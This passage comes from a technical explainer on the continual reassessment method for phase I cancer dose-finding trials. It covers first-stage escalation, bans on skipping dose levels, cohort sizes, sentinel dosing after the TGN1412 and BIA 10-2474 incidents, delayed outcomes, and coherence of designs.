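Patient 10 got level 2, whose estimated DLT probability was closest to the target, and had no DLT. The estimate of a rose to 0.759, which kept patient 11 at level 2. The remaining patients also received level 2. But by the same calculation, a second patient in a row without a DLT would have raised the estimate of a to 0.80 and sent patient 12 back to level 3.

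Under the 1990 design, the first patient would have received level 3, with a 55 percent chance of no DLT. If there was no DLT, the power model with the 1990 prior would have sent the second patient to level 4, where the true DLT risk was 60 percent. The two-stage trial never went above level 3, but it treated six patients at lower levels first and then three at level 3 before reacting.

### How fast the first stage should climb

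O'Quigley and Conaway report that a two-stage CRM performs about equally well with any reasonable first stage. The choice matters more to the patients treated in that stage. If the true risk of a DLT at a dose level is 50 percent, a rule that treats one patient per level has a one in two chance of moving past that level without a DLT, compared with one in eight for a rule that requires three patients without a DLT.

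Jia treats the right speed of escalation as an open question and describes NeuSTART, a trial designed to escalate slowly. It tested five dose levels of lovastatin in people who had just had a stroke, with a target DLT rate of only 10 percent. The first stage assigned 3, 3, 6, 9 and 12 patients to successive levels. The groups were large because a small group gives little information about so low a risk. At a dose with a true DLT risk of 10 percent, the chance of seeing no DLT is 73 percent with three patients and 28 percent with twelve. The five groups add up to 33 patients, the size of the whole trial, so if nobody had had a DLT, the model would never have been used to choose a dose.

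NeuSTART's designers found these numbers by trial and error. Jia developed an algorithm to replace that process. It searches for the most cautious first stage that will not lead the model to raise the dose right after the first DLT.

Doctors can also use milder side effects to decide how fast to raise the dose. O'Quigley and Conaway describe a design that grades each patient's worst side effect from 0 (none) to 4 (a DLT). The trial treats one patient per level as long as the grades are 0 or 1. After the first grade 2, it treats a second patient at the same level, then a third unless the second had no side effects. If three patients at that level have no DLT, the trial moves up. If side effects are mild again at the next level, the trial returns to one patient at a time, so a single unusual reaction does not slow it permanently. This scheme uses information that the basic CRM discards. *Enhancing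 Dose Selection in Phase I Cancer Trials* (2024) proposes adding the milder side effects to the model itself.

A first stage can also end after a fixed number of patients. Bartroff and Lai simulated 24-patient trials in which the first six patients followed a modified 3+3 rule before a model took over. This led to substantially fewer DLTs and overdoses than using the model from the start. They found that switching after a quarter to a third of the patients worked well, because it left time to check the model against real results before relying on it.

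### The rViscumin trial

Paoletti and colleagues used a two-stage CRM to test rViscumin, a lectin protein, in patients with solid tumours. They started at 10 nanograms per kilogram, which was 1 percent of the MTD in dogs, and aimed for a DLT rate of 20 percent. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2020) describes the first stage, in which each dose level had one patient, or three if the first had a side effect of grade 2 or higher that was not a DLT.

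The first ten patients received 10, 20, 40, 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600, 2,400 and 3,200 nanograms, and none had even a moderate side effect. Patient 11 received 4,000 nanograms and had severe weakness, which counted as a DLT. The team specified a skeleton only after that. The fitted model gave an 18 percent risk of a DLT at 3,200 nanograms, and patient 12 received that dose.

The next DLT came at patient 26, who had a sharp rise in liver enzymes at 4,800 nanograms. When the safety committee met, it also reconsidered patient 11, whose weakness had passed within a day, and decided that this event should not have counted as a DLT. Based on the revised estimates, patient 27 received a higher dose of 5,600 nanograms. The trial ended after 37 patients, three of whom had a DLT by the final count. The MTD was 5,600 nanograms, with an estimated DLT risk of 16 percent and a 95 percent confidence interval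 from 6 to 44 percent.

Burnett and colleagues note that the trial would have selected a lower dose if the committee had not reclassified the first DLT. They count this in the CRM's favour, because the statisticians could refit the model to the corrected data. But it also shows a weakness in ending the first stage after a single DLT. The trial switched to the model because of a reaction that doctors later decided was not a DLT, and the model had chosen doses for 15 patients before they corrected the error. This error slowed escalation, but if doctors had instead failed to count a real DLT, the faster first-stage rule would have stayed in use at doses that were already dangerous.

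### What a low start costs

The ten lowest doses of rViscumin were easy to tolerate but, as Burnett and colleagues remark, presumably did nothing against the cancer. The final MTD was 560 times the starting dose. Wheeler and colleagues calculated that a 3+3 trial would have treated at least 36 patients below that dose, so the fast first stage avoided much of this low-dose treatment. But the people who took the first doses still had little prospect of benefit, which is the problem O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher had wanted to avoid.

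The waste is greatest when animals are much more sensitive to a drug than people are. Conventional trials raise the dose by 100, 67, 50 and 40 percent, and then by 33 percent at each step after that. Six steps multiply the dose by about 12, which is enough if the human MTD is close to the lethal dose in mice. But people clear the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin from the body much faster than mice do, and Rubinstein and Simon report that its human MTD is five times the lethal dose in mice. That is 50 times the usual starting dose and takes eleven steps to reach. A trial with three patients per level would treat 33 people before reaching it.

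Underdosing was common in practice. Rubinstein and Simon cite a study of phase I trials at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center between 1991 and 1993, in which 23 percent of patients received less than half the dose that the trial eventually chose. Simon and colleagues tested faster escalation in simulations based on 20 real trials. A conventional design with 40 percent steps left an average of 23 patients per trial with no side effects above mild, which they took as a sign of too low a dose. A faster design treated one patient per level until the first DLT or the second moderate side effect, and gave higher doses in later courses to patients who tolerated the drug well. This reduced the number to about eight, and doubling the size of the early steps reduced it to below five. The average number of patients with a DLT rose only slightly.

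## Moving up one dose level at a time

The no-skipping rule prevents the large jumps that can follow a low start by limiting each increase to one dose level. If c is the level that the last patient or cohort received and m is the level that the model recommends, then:

next level = the smaller of m and c + 1

*Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (Lee and Ji, 2025) limits each increase to one dose level, even when the model's recommended dose is two or more levels higher. The rule has no effect when the recommended dose is the same as the current one or lower.

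The rule's effect depends on the model. In the six-level example, suppose the trial starts at level 1, treats one patient at a time and has no DLTs. The power model recommends level 3 for the second patient and level 4 for the third. With the rule, those two patients get levels 2 and 3, and the fourth gets level 4, so the rule delays level 4 by one patient. The logistic model recommends level 5 for the second patient, so the rule sets every dose until the trial reaches level 5 or someone has a DLT.

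Some trials count from the highest level that anyone has received instead of the current one. The rViscumin trial was one of these. Wheeler and colleagues report that it could not skip an untested level. The two versions differ only after the dose has come down. Suppose a trial with the power model starts at level 3. The first patient has a DLT, so the second gets level 1 and has none. The safety committee then decides that the first patient's reaction was not a DLT, as the rViscumin committee did with patient 11. The refitted model recommends level 4. The third patient gets level 2 if the trial counts from the current level, but level 4 if it counts from the highest level tried.

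The second version saves time because the trial does not have to go back up one level at a time through levels already tried. But a level counts as tried even if only one person has taken it, and the trial can return in one move to a level where someone had a DLT. It is not always clear which version a protocol uses. *Phase I Study of a Combination of Fluvastatin and Celecoxib in Children*, a report on a brain tumour trial, describes choosing the dose closest to the target "without skipping a level", which could mean either version.

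There is normally no limit on how many levels the dose can drop at once. In Garrett-Mayer's summary of the design by Goodman and colleagues, the dose can rise by only one level at a time, but decreases can be large. A limit on decreases would keep patients on doses that the model already estimates to be too toxic. For example, after DLTs at level 5, the next cohort might have to take level 4 even if level 2 was the best dose according to the estimates.

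### The limits that Faries proposed

Faries published an early set of at least three such limits in 1994, the same year as the criticism by Korn's team. Faries, Korn's team and Møller all proposed modifications of the CRM that gave the first patient the lowest dose, whatever the skeleton, and did not allow the trial to skip doses on the way up, according to *Adaptive prior variance calibration in the Bayesian continual reassessment method* (Zhang, Braun and Taylor, 2012). Wheeler and colleagues also credit Faries with the rule that if the last patient had a DLT, the next one cannot get a higher dose, even if the model recommends it.

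In the six-level example, the first rule starts the first patient at level 1 instead of level 3. Under the second rule, the next patient gets level 2, although the model would have chosen level 3 or 5. If that patient has a DLT, the third rule keeps the following patient at level 2 or below. None of these rules changes the model's estimates. If patients keep tolerating the drug, the trial can still reach the high doses the model recommended, but later and with results from the levels in between.

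The ban on skipping dose levels became common practice. Zhang and colleagues write that the CRM usually does not allow skipping during escalation, and Wheeler and colleagues include the ban in the settings they recommend as a starting point for new trials.

### What the rule prevents

Suppose a trial has five dose levels with true DLT risks of 5, 20, 45, 65 and 80 percent, and a target of 20 percent, so level 2 is the MTD. The first three patients take level 1 without a DLT, and the model recommends level 5, as it did in Paris. If three patients then took level 5, an average of 2.4 would have a DLT, and the chance of at least two having one would be 90 percent.

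With the no-skipping rule, the next three patients get level 2. To make the test a hard one, assume that the model goes on recommending level 5 until someone has a DLT:

| Level | True risk | Chance of getting there with no DLT on the way | Average DLTs among three patients there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 100% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 45% | 51% | 1.35 |
| 4 | 65% | 8.5% | 1.95 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.4% | 2.4 |

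The trial reaches level 5 only if none of the nine patients at levels 2 to 4 has a DLT, which has a probability of (0.80 × 0.55 × 0.35)³, or about 0.4 percent. On average, the trial has about 1.5 DLTs by the end of the first cohort in which any occur, nearly all of them at levels 2 and 3. The unrestricted trial has an average of 2.4, all at level 5, where they may also be more severe.

The rule does not stop the trial from overshooting. Just over half of these trials go on to treat three patients at level 3, which has more than twice the target risk. The protection also depends on how many patients are treated at each level. With one patient per level, the chance of reaching level 5 without a DLT rises from 0.4 percent to 15 percent.

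### How far apart the levels are

The no-skipping rule limits how many levels a trial can move up at once, but it doesn't limit the increase in milligrams or risk. Garrett-Mayer points out that level numbers are only names, and that doctors have to choose the doses behind them. If levels 1 to 3 are 100, 200 and 300 milligrams, the rule allows the second cohort twice the first dose, but if they are 100, 1,000 and 10,000 milligrams, it allows ten times the first dose. Rubinstein and Simon note that Goodman's team adopted the one-step limit without giving guidance on how to define the steps.

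The dose steps in the Paris trial were very uneven, with increases of 100, 200, 67 and 20 percent, so the rule would have allowed the dose to triple between levels 2 and 3. The investigators' sixfold increase broke the rule because it skipped 1 mg, but it would have been a single step if their list had not included that dose.

Doctors call the conventional scheme, whose increases shrink from 100 to 33 percent, modified Fibonacci steps. The name comes from the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, although in that sequence the increases settle at about 61 percent. Simon and colleagues used fixed 40 percent steps in their simulations because they saw no real justification for the Fibonacci ones. The table shows the dose as a multiple of the starting dose:

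| Steps taken | Fibonacci steps | Fixed 40% steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 22 | 15 |
| 11 | 52 | 40 |

If the MTD is ten times the starting dose, as the mouse tests predict, the two schemes take about equally long to reach it, at six Fibonacci steps or seven fixed ones. But the Fibonacci scheme takes its large steps early, when doctors expect to be far below the MTD, and smaller ones later. That is sensible if the animal tests were right. If people are much more sensitive to the drug than mice, though, the MTD may be just above the first dose, and a first step that doubles the dose is then the most dangerous one in the trial.

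In practice, readers can infer little about the doses from the term "modified Fibonacci". Penel and Kramar (2012), in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, collected the doses from 81 trials that had used the term to describe their steps. In the 58 trials that reached a fifth level, the dose there ranged from 1.2 to 33 times the first dose, with a median of 5.3. Thirteen of the 81 trials had at least one step far larger than the scheme allows. Penel and Kramar advise researchers to drop the term and list each dose. With that list, an ethics committee could also judge how much a promise not to skip levels would protect patients.

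Even regular dose steps can bring irregular steps in risk. The prostate cancer drug AZD3514 is an example. James, Symeonides and colleagues (2016), in *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology*, took data from a completed trial and counted moderate or worse nausea or vomiting as a DLT. Each level doubled the daily dose:

| Daily dose | Patients with a DLT |
|---|---|
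| 250 mg | 0 of 6 |
| 500 mg | 0 of 6 |
| 1,000 mg | 1 of 6 |
| 2,000 mg | 3 of 6 |
| 4,000 mg | 4 of 4 |

The numbers are small, but the observed rate went from 17 to 50 percent in one step and from 50 to 100 percent in the next. A trial that never skipped a level could have made both moves. Smaller steps would have helped. Two 40 percent increases roughly double a dose, so a trial using them would have tested about 1,400 mg between 1,000 and 2,000. But nobody knew beforehand where the curve was steep, and adding a level between every pair would have slowed the whole trial.

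The choice of skeleton can also slow escalation. James and colleagues tried six skeletons on these data, and one of them, shaped like an S, put a sharp rise in risk just above 1,000 mg. With that skeleton, the model never assigned anyone 2,000 mg. This spared patients a toxic dose because the guess happened to be right. A wrong guess could have kept the trial at too low a dose, and James and colleagues remark that doctors might have wanted to test 2,000 mg before ruling it out.

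Some designs cap the size of each dose increase directly. In one of Garrett-Mayer's simulated trials, doctors could give any whole number of milligrams, but no increase could exceed 400 mg. The first dose was 1,060 mg, so the first increase could be at most 38 percent. Penel and Kramar mention designs that never more than double the dose. Such caps work the same way however the doctors divide up the dose range, but like the no-skipping rule, they do not limit the risk itself. Babb and colleagues proposed a rule that does aim to limit risk, by requiring a low probability of exceeding the MTD. But that probability comes from the model, which doctors have reason to distrust early in a trial. This is a good argument for using both a cap on the increase and a limit on estimated risk, since the cap still holds when the model is wrong.

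### The case for allowing skips

One argument against the rule is that it limits the jumps without fixing their cause. Zhang and colleagues think the aggressive jumps in two published case studies, one of them Møller's, came entirely from a mismatch between the prior's variance and the skeleton. A statistician who matched the two properly might not need the rule. Zhang and colleagues describe a prior, developed by Lee and Cheung, that makes every level about equally likely to be the MTD. They give its variance for a trial with five levels, a skeleton of 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50 percent, and a target of 20 percent.

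Working through that trial with the logistic model partly supports the argument. If three patients take level 1 without a DLT, the model assigns the next cohort to level 5 under the exponential prior and to level 3 under the Lee and Cheung prior. The better prior makes the jump smaller, but the trial still skips level 2. This is hard to avoid after a low start, because the doctors guessed that the MTD was level 3, and three patients without a DLT at level 1 give the model no reason to choose a lower level. A better prior can stop the model from going far above the doctors' guess, but a separate rule is needed to make the trial test the levels below it.

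The AZD3514 re-analysis is the most direct evidence that the rule against skipping levels may be unnecessary. James and colleagues let the model skip levels to see whether it would. With all six skeletons, it never recommended moving more than one level in either direction, and it always chose 1,000 mg, the highest dose at which fewer than a third of patients had a DLT. The model needed 10 to 15 patients and treated four of them below that dose, while a 3+3 design on the same data needed 18 and treated six below it.

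However, the model had little opportunity to skip a level. The design treated two patients per level and moved up one level at a time until the first DLT, which patient 5 had at 1,000 mg. The model began choosing doses only after that, when two levels remained above 1,000 mg. The Paris model made its jump before any patient had a DLT, a period when the re-analysis used a fixed rule to choose doses. The result therefore supports a narrower claim, that a trial may not need the limit after the first DLT. It also comes from one drug and one fixed order of outcomes.

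A ban on skipping would not have prevented another overshoot in the re-analysis. With four of the six skeletons, the model assigned a fifth patient to 2,000 mg after two of the first four patients at that dose had had a DLT. That dose was at most one level above the MTD, so no rule about skipping applied.

The stronger argument for skipping levels is that it can shorten the trial and reduce the number of patients it needs. Garrett-Mayer reports that Møller compared the original CRM, a version that could not skip levels, and a version with a simple first stage. The original treated too many patients at high doses, but the version that could not skip needed many more patients than either of the others. Without skipping, each additional low level adds time and patients. If the MTD is level 10 and each cohort takes a month to assess, the trial needs nine months to reach it.

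The accelerated designs that Simon and colleagues simulated reduced this drawback. Some of them doubled the early steps, which amounts to skipping every other level. But these designs also treated one patient per level and slowed down at the second moderate side effect. When the CRM skips levels, it has neither safeguard unless the designers add it.

Doctors can also save time by testing fewer dose levels. Wheeler and colleagues suggest between four and eight, and warn that too many can slow escalation towards the MTD. But fewer levels over the same range means wider steps, so moving up one wide step may give a patient the same dose as skipping two narrow ones. Before relying on a ban on skipping, a trial team therefore needs to check the largest increase in milligrams between adjacent levels, and what is known about the drug's toxicity at the higher of those two doses.

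## Treating more than one patient before each decision

Moving up one dose level at a time protects patients only if doctors learn something at each level, and they learn very little from a single patient's result. In most later versions of the CRM, doctors therefore treat patients in cohorts, groups that receive the same dose before the next decision. According to Garrett-Mayer's summary, the 1995 revision by Goodman and colleagues allowed cohorts of one, two or three patients.

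In *Continual reassessment method*, O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher treated patients one at a time so that each person's dose would reflect every earlier result. Rubinstein and Simon call the move to cohorts of three a "retreat" from that idea and give two reasons for it. The practical reason was that patients usually enrol in phase I trials faster than a one-at-a-time design can treat them. The more important reason was safety, because the model would have more data before each change of dose.

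### What a clean cohort proves

If a dose has a true DLT risk of p, the chance that none of m patients has a DLT is:

(1 − p)^m

| True risk | 1 patient | 2 patients | 3 patients | 6 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 53% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 26% |
| 35% | 65% | 42% | 27% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 30% | 9% | 3% | 0.1% |

A cohort of three is quite good at detecting a very toxic dose but much worse at detecting a moderately toxic one. When each patient's risk of a DLT is 35 percent, well above most targets, more than a quarter of cohorts have none.

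The same formula is behind the earlier figure from Rubinstein and Simon, that three clean results, meaning no DLTs, rule out only risks above about 55 percent with 90 percent confidence. Setting the chance to 10 percent and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.10^(1/3) = 0.54

By the same calculation, one patient without a DLT rules out only risks above 90 percent, two in a row rule out risks above 68 percent, and six rule out risks above 32 percent. Ruling out risks above 20 percent would take 11 in a row, about half the patients in a typical trial.

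### More DLTs at lower doses

The drawback of a cohort is that several people take a dose before anyone knows whether it is too high. The five-level example used earlier for the no-skipping rule shows what this means in practice. The true risks were 5, 20, 45, 65 and 80 percent, and level 2 was the MTD. Suppose the trial is at level 2 and moves up one level after every cohort without a DLT. By the end of the first cohort with a DLT, the results are:

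| | One patient per level | Three patients per level |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of patients treated | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Average number of DLTs | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Chance of reaching level 4 | 44% | 8.5% |
| Chance of reaching level 5 | 15% | 0.4% |

Treating patients in cohorts of three leads to more DLTs than treating them one at a time, but at less toxic doses. Doctors who expect DLTs to be brief and treatable might prefer to treat one patient at a time, while those who fear that a high dose could kill someone have good reason to choose cohorts.

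Treating patients in cohorts also means updating the model less often. In a trial of 24 patients, the dose can change 23 times if they enter one at a time, but only seven times if they enter in groups of three. In the six-level example from the first section, the second patient had a DLT at level 4 and the third patient received level 2. If the second patient had been part of a cohort of three, two more people would have received level 4.

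Cohorts also do not prevent the model from recommending large jumps in dose. In the same example, it jumped further after three patients had tolerated level 1 than after one had, so larger cohorts work best together with a limit on the size of each step.

Wheeler and colleagues write that cohorts of one perform better statistically, although larger cohorts can shorten the trial and still do better than the 3+3 design. The difference between cohort sizes may be small. *Two-dimensional calibration-free odds design for phase I drug-combination trials* describes simulations of a different design, which tests pairs of drugs, with 60 patients per trial. Trials with cohorts of one, two and three found the MTD about equally often, and those with cohorts of three did best in most scenarios.

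Simulations by Garrett-Mayer suggest that the number of patients matters more than the number of updates. With 30 patients in ten cohorts of three, 58 percent of trials chose a dose within 250 milligrams of the right one, 1,656 milligrams. With 50 patients in ten cohorts of five, 69 percent did. With 60 patients in twenty cohorts of three, 72 percent did, so twice as many updates and ten more patients added only three points. However, she tested a single dose-toxicity curve, and the gain could be larger with others. She thinks safety should largely determine cohort size, ahead of precision and cost.

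Wheeler and colleagues recommend cohorts of one to three patients, but no larger than the maximum number of patients divided by the number of dose levels. A trial with 20 patients and eight levels should therefore use cohorts of one or two. With cohorts of three, it could run out of patients before reaching the top level.

### Staggered dosing

Doctors can reduce the danger to a cohort by treating one person first and waiting before they treat the others. Regulators began to insist on this after a disastrous trial in London in March 2006. It was the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activates the immune system's T cells. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that eight healthy men received infusions ten minutes apart, six of the drug and two of a placebo. Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes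 after an infusion, by which time most of the group had already received theirs. All six men who received the drug were critically ill within 16 hours, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys, but they all survived.

The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) notes that neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee had questioned the short intervals. It recommends that every first-in-human protocol set and justify a "proper interval" between participants, at least as long as the drug is expected to take to reach its peak concentration or effect. In this trial, all six men reacted within 90 minutes, so waiting two hours after dosing the first man would probably have spared the other five. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that a British expert group made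 a similar recommendation for novel, higher-risk drugs, with one person receiving the first dose and enough time for any reaction to develop before anyone else received it.

The European Medicines Agency now expects sentinel dosing in every cohort of a first-in-human trial unless the sponsor can justify doing otherwise. Under its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, one person receives the drug first, and if the trial has a placebo group, another can receive the placebo at the same time. The doctors then observe them for a period that depends on the drug and how much is known about it, and review the data before treating the rest of the cohort.

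A short wait does not help with harm that develops slowly. In a French trial in 2016, healthy volunteers took BIA 10-2474, which blocks the enzyme fatty acid amide hydrolase. According to *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase*, 84 volunteers in earlier cohorts had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams, or up to 20 milligrams a day for ten days, without a severe reaction. Six people then began taking 50 milligrams a day. Three of the four whose data the doctors could publish developed a rapidly worsening neurological illness, and one volunteer in the trial died. Since people had tolerated a single dose twice as large, watching one volunteer for a day after the first 50-milligram dose would probably have revealed nothing.

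*The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* records that the EMA wrote its first guideline after the TGN1412 trial and revised it after this death. The revised version also covers the time between cohorts. Before each dose increase, doctors must review the data from all earlier cohorts, not just the latest, so that they notice reactions that appeared after the previous decision. A sponsor must apply for a formal change to the protocol to shorten the review period.

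Neither trial used the CRM, and both enrolled healthy people, who could expect no medical benefit. But a cancer drug can also cause a sudden reaction, and Wheeler and colleagues warn that regulators may require doctors in a CRM trial to observe the first patient in a cohort before treating the others. This need not take long. If doctors watch each patient for 28 days, a cohort of three takes 28 days when treated together and 84 when treated one at a time. Starting the first patient a week before the other two takes 35 days. If the first patient has a DLT within that week, the statistician can refit the model at once, and the other two can receive a lower dose.

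### Waiting for results

Slow side effects also create a practical problem, because new patients keep arriving while the doctors wait. Thall, Lee and colleagues (1999), in *Accrual Strategies for Phase I Trials with Delayed Patient Outcome*, studied this with simulations based on a leukaemia trial at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center. The trial had seven dose levels and 30 patients, started at level 3 and did not skip untried levels on the way up. The target was unusually high, at 40 percent, because this leukaemia kills within a few months if treatment fails.

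Doctors needed five weeks to see whether a patient had a DLT. About 1.15 patients arrived each week, so nearly six arrived during each wait. Doubling the wait affects the design in the same way as doubling the arrival rate, because the effect depends on how many patients arrive before a result is known.

Treating 30 patients one at a time, with a full wait after each, takes 150 weeks. Cohorts of two cut this to 75 weeks and cohorts of three to 50, plus the time needed to fill each cohort. Adding a second patient to each cohort saves 75 weeks, and adding a third saves only 25 more. In the simulations, too, adding the second patient produced the largest drops in the length of the trial and in the number of people turned away, who received standard treatment instead. Thall's team assumed that one patient in five could not wait at all.

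Some of the waiting is unnecessary, because the model would sometimes give the same next dose whatever happens to the patients still under observation. Investigators can then treat the next cohort immediately. Thall and colleagues call this the "look-ahead" option and recommend always using it. It helps most when patients enter one at a time.

They also tested a design with no waiting, in which every patient is treated on arrival at the dose that currently looks best. The table shows how often each approach chose the right dose:

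| True MTD | Singly | In twos | In threes | On arrival, 1.15 a week | On arrival, 3 a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 70% | 70% | 68% | 64% | 57% |
| Level 3 | 58% | 63% | 59% | 57% | 61% |
| Level 5 | 55% | 58% | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| Level 7 | 69% | 62% | 57% | 53% | 33% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 simulated trials, so gaps of up to about four points could be due to chance. Among the designs that wait, cohort size makes a clear difference only when the MTD is level 7, probably because the trial has to pass through levels 3 to 6 first. That takes at least 12 of the 30 patients in cohorts of three, but only four if patients enter one at a time.

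Treating patients on arrival works worst when they arrive quickly. At three a week, 15 people, half of the trial, enrol before the first result is complete. If the MTD is level 1, all 15 start two levels too high. Thall and colleagues found that this design carried a much higher risk of toxicity in that case. A later variant, the time-to-event CRM, makes better use of the waiting period by giving partial weight to patients who have completed part of it without a DLT.

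Cohorts are better when the trial has a deadline, although treating patients singly can be better when patients are scarce. Thall and colleagues also simulated trials that stopped after 35 weeks, with 1.15 patients arriving each week. Trials that treated patients singly had time for only 7 to 11 of them on average and chose the right dose 30 to 50 percent of the time, depending on the true MTD. Trials with cohorts of three treated 18 to 21 patients and chose the right dose 45 to 58 percent of the time.

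A hospital with several trials open at once can offer a patient a place in another trial instead of turning them away. Thall and colleagues advise enrolling each new patient in the trial closest to completion. When they simulated 13 overlapping trials and always enrolled the next patient in the one with the fewest patients, one trial took eight years.

### When a cohort is incomplete

Real trials often don't keep to the planned cohort size. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics*, examined 45 published phase I trials, 44 of which planned cohorts of three. Only ten trials kept to their plan throughout, and about a quarter of all cohorts were larger or smaller than intended. Doctors may add patients to better understand an ambiguous side effect. A cohort may also lose a patient who drops out or whose results are unusable.

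Park's team give an example in which three patients enrol on days 1, 7 and 15, and each needs 28 days of observation. On day 38, the doctors find they cannot use the third patient's results. Replacing that patient would delay the next decision by at least another 28 days. The 3+3 design has no rule for most cohorts of two, four or five patients, so doctors have to improvise, but the CRM can update its estimates with any number of results.

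In simulations with a target of 30 percent, the CRM chose the right dose about 60 percent of the time. Park and colleagues found that irregular cohorts like those in the real trials lowered this by less than one percentage point on average. The results were similar when half of all cohorts had the wrong size. But these are averages over whole trials, and a missing result matters more to the patients treated next. If the two remaining patients in the example had no DLT, the doctors could rule out only risks above 68 percent before raising the dose, instead of those above 54 percent.

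## No escalation after a toxicity, and conflicts between added rules and the model

Whatever the cohort size, doctors are reluctant to raise the dose right after a DLT. Faries forbade it in 1994. Cheung (2005), in *Coherence principles in dose-finding studies*, turned the idea into a property that statisticians can check for any design, and called it coherence. A design is coherent in escalation if it never raises the dose when the previous patient had a DLT. It is coherent in de-escalation if it never lowers the dose when the previous patient had none. A single possible sequence of results that leads to a forbidden move makes the design incoherent, however unlikely that sequence is.

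For cohorts, Cheung compares the proportion of patients with a DLT to the target. The next cohort must not get a higher dose if the proportion is at or above the target, or a lower dose if it is at or below the target. One DLT among three patients (33 percent) therefore rules out an increase when the target is 30 percent, and a decrease when the target is 35 percent. One DLT among six patients (17 percent) does not rule out an increase when the target is 20 percent.

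The principle is ethical, and Cheung notes that the most efficient design for learning about the dose-toxicity curve may violate it. Wages, Iasonos and colleagues show in *Coherence principles in interval-based dose finding* that two designs without a dose-toxicity curve, the Bayesian optimal interval and Keyboard methods, also violate it.

### Why the original method is coherent

The one-stage Bayesian CRM needs no extra rule to be coherent. Suppose a patient has a DLT at a level with skeleton value s. Under the power model, the Bayesian update multiplies the weight of each possible a by s^a, which shrinks as a grows. This shifts weight towards small values of a, so the mean of a falls and the estimated risk rises at every level.

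The remaining step is to show that higher estimates can't lead to a higher dose. Let k be the level the patient received and j any higher level. The patient received k rather than j because k's estimate was at least as close to the target. Since k's estimate is the lower of the two, their midpoint was at or above the target. The DLT raises both estimates and therefore their midpoint, so j's estimate still can't be closer to the target than k's. The same argument in reverse shows that the dose never decreases after a patient without a DLT.

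The proof assumes that the patient received the dose the model had chosen. Park and Liu (2020) write in *On the coherence of model-based dose-finding designs for drug combination trials* that Cheung's result holds for a trial that starts at the prior guess of the MTD. A low starting dose, a simple first stage or a ban on skipping dose levels can each keep a patient below the dose the model chose, and then the proof no longer applies.

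### How a cautious first stage can break coherence

Take the two-stage trial that O'Quigley and Shen simulated, with its skeleton of 4, 7, 20, 35, 55 and 70 percent and its target of 20 percent, but suppose that a more cautious team treats six patients per level instead of three. Nobody has a DLT at level 1. At level 2, five patients have none, and then the sixth, patient 12, has one. The model now takes over, and the probability of the results so far is:

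(1 − 0.04^a)⁶ × (1 − 0.07^a)⁵ × 0.07^a

This is highest at a = 0.876, which gives estimated risks of 10 percent at level 2 and 24 percent at level 3. The estimate for level 3 is closer to the target, so patient 13 gets a higher dose immediately after patient 12's DLT. In O'Quigley and Shen's simulation, the true risk at level 3 was 45 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for smaller first stages. In each row, the last patient at level 2 has the first DLT:

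| Patients per level | Fitted a | Estimated risk at level 2 | Estimated risk at level 3 | Next patient's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 19% | 36% | 2 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 14% | 31% | 2 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 12% | 27% | 3 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 10% | 24% | 3 |

The more cautious first stages lead to a dose increase after a DLT. After 11 patients without a DLT, the best-fitting curve put the risk at zero at every dose level, so the model would have recommended level 6. Patient 12's DLT lowered the recommendation to level 3, but the first stage had kept the trial at level 2, so this was still an increase. Cheung calls a first stage and a model incompatible when they conflict in this way.

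A prior does not remove the problem. *Coherence of two-stage CRM*, part of the documentation for the free software package dfcrm, checks a design with a first stage of three patients per level and the skeleton from Goodman's six-level example. The design is coherent with a target of 20 percent but incoherent with a target of 30 percent. If the third patient at level 2 has the first DLT, the estimated DLT rates under the package's standard prior are about 19 percent at level 2 and 31 percent at level 3. The trial then stays at level 2 if the target is 20 percent but escalates to level 3 if it is 30 percent.

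This can happen without a separate first stage. A trial with a 30 percent target that used the model from the beginning, started at level 1, treated patients in threes and never skipped a level would give the first six patients the same doses. It would also then move to level 3 after one of the three patients at level 2 had a DLT. Together, three of the usual safety changes can therefore lead to an escalation that the fourth forbids.

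A first stage with cohorts of three often escalates too slowly to be coherent with the model. Jia, Ivanova and Lee (2017), in *Selection of the initial design for the Two-Stage Continual Reassessment Method*, use the example of a 15-patient trial with five levels and a target of 25 percent. They start with one patient per level and add patients one at a time, checking for coherence after each addition. The most cautious coherent plan has two patients at each of the first four levels. Adding a third patient at level 4 makes the plan incoherent, because if that patient has the first DLT, the model moves the trial up to level 5. They found that low targets or few dose levels allow a slower first stage. With targets of 25 or 33 percent, or with more levels, only one or two patients per level may be possible.

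### Is escalating after a DLT always wrong?

In the 12-patient example, one of the six patients at level 2 had a DLT, a rate below the target. Moving up would have been coherent by Cheung's definition for groups if the six had formed a single cohort, but not if they had entered in two cohorts of three, because one DLT in three patients is above the target.

Coherence also depends on the order of results, which the model ignores. Suppose the DLT had come first at level 2, in patient 7, and the next three patients had none. The estimates would then have been 12 percent at level 2 and 28 percent at level 3, and patient 11 would have been treated at level 3. Few doctors would have objected, even though they would have had less evidence that level 2 was safe than in the original example.

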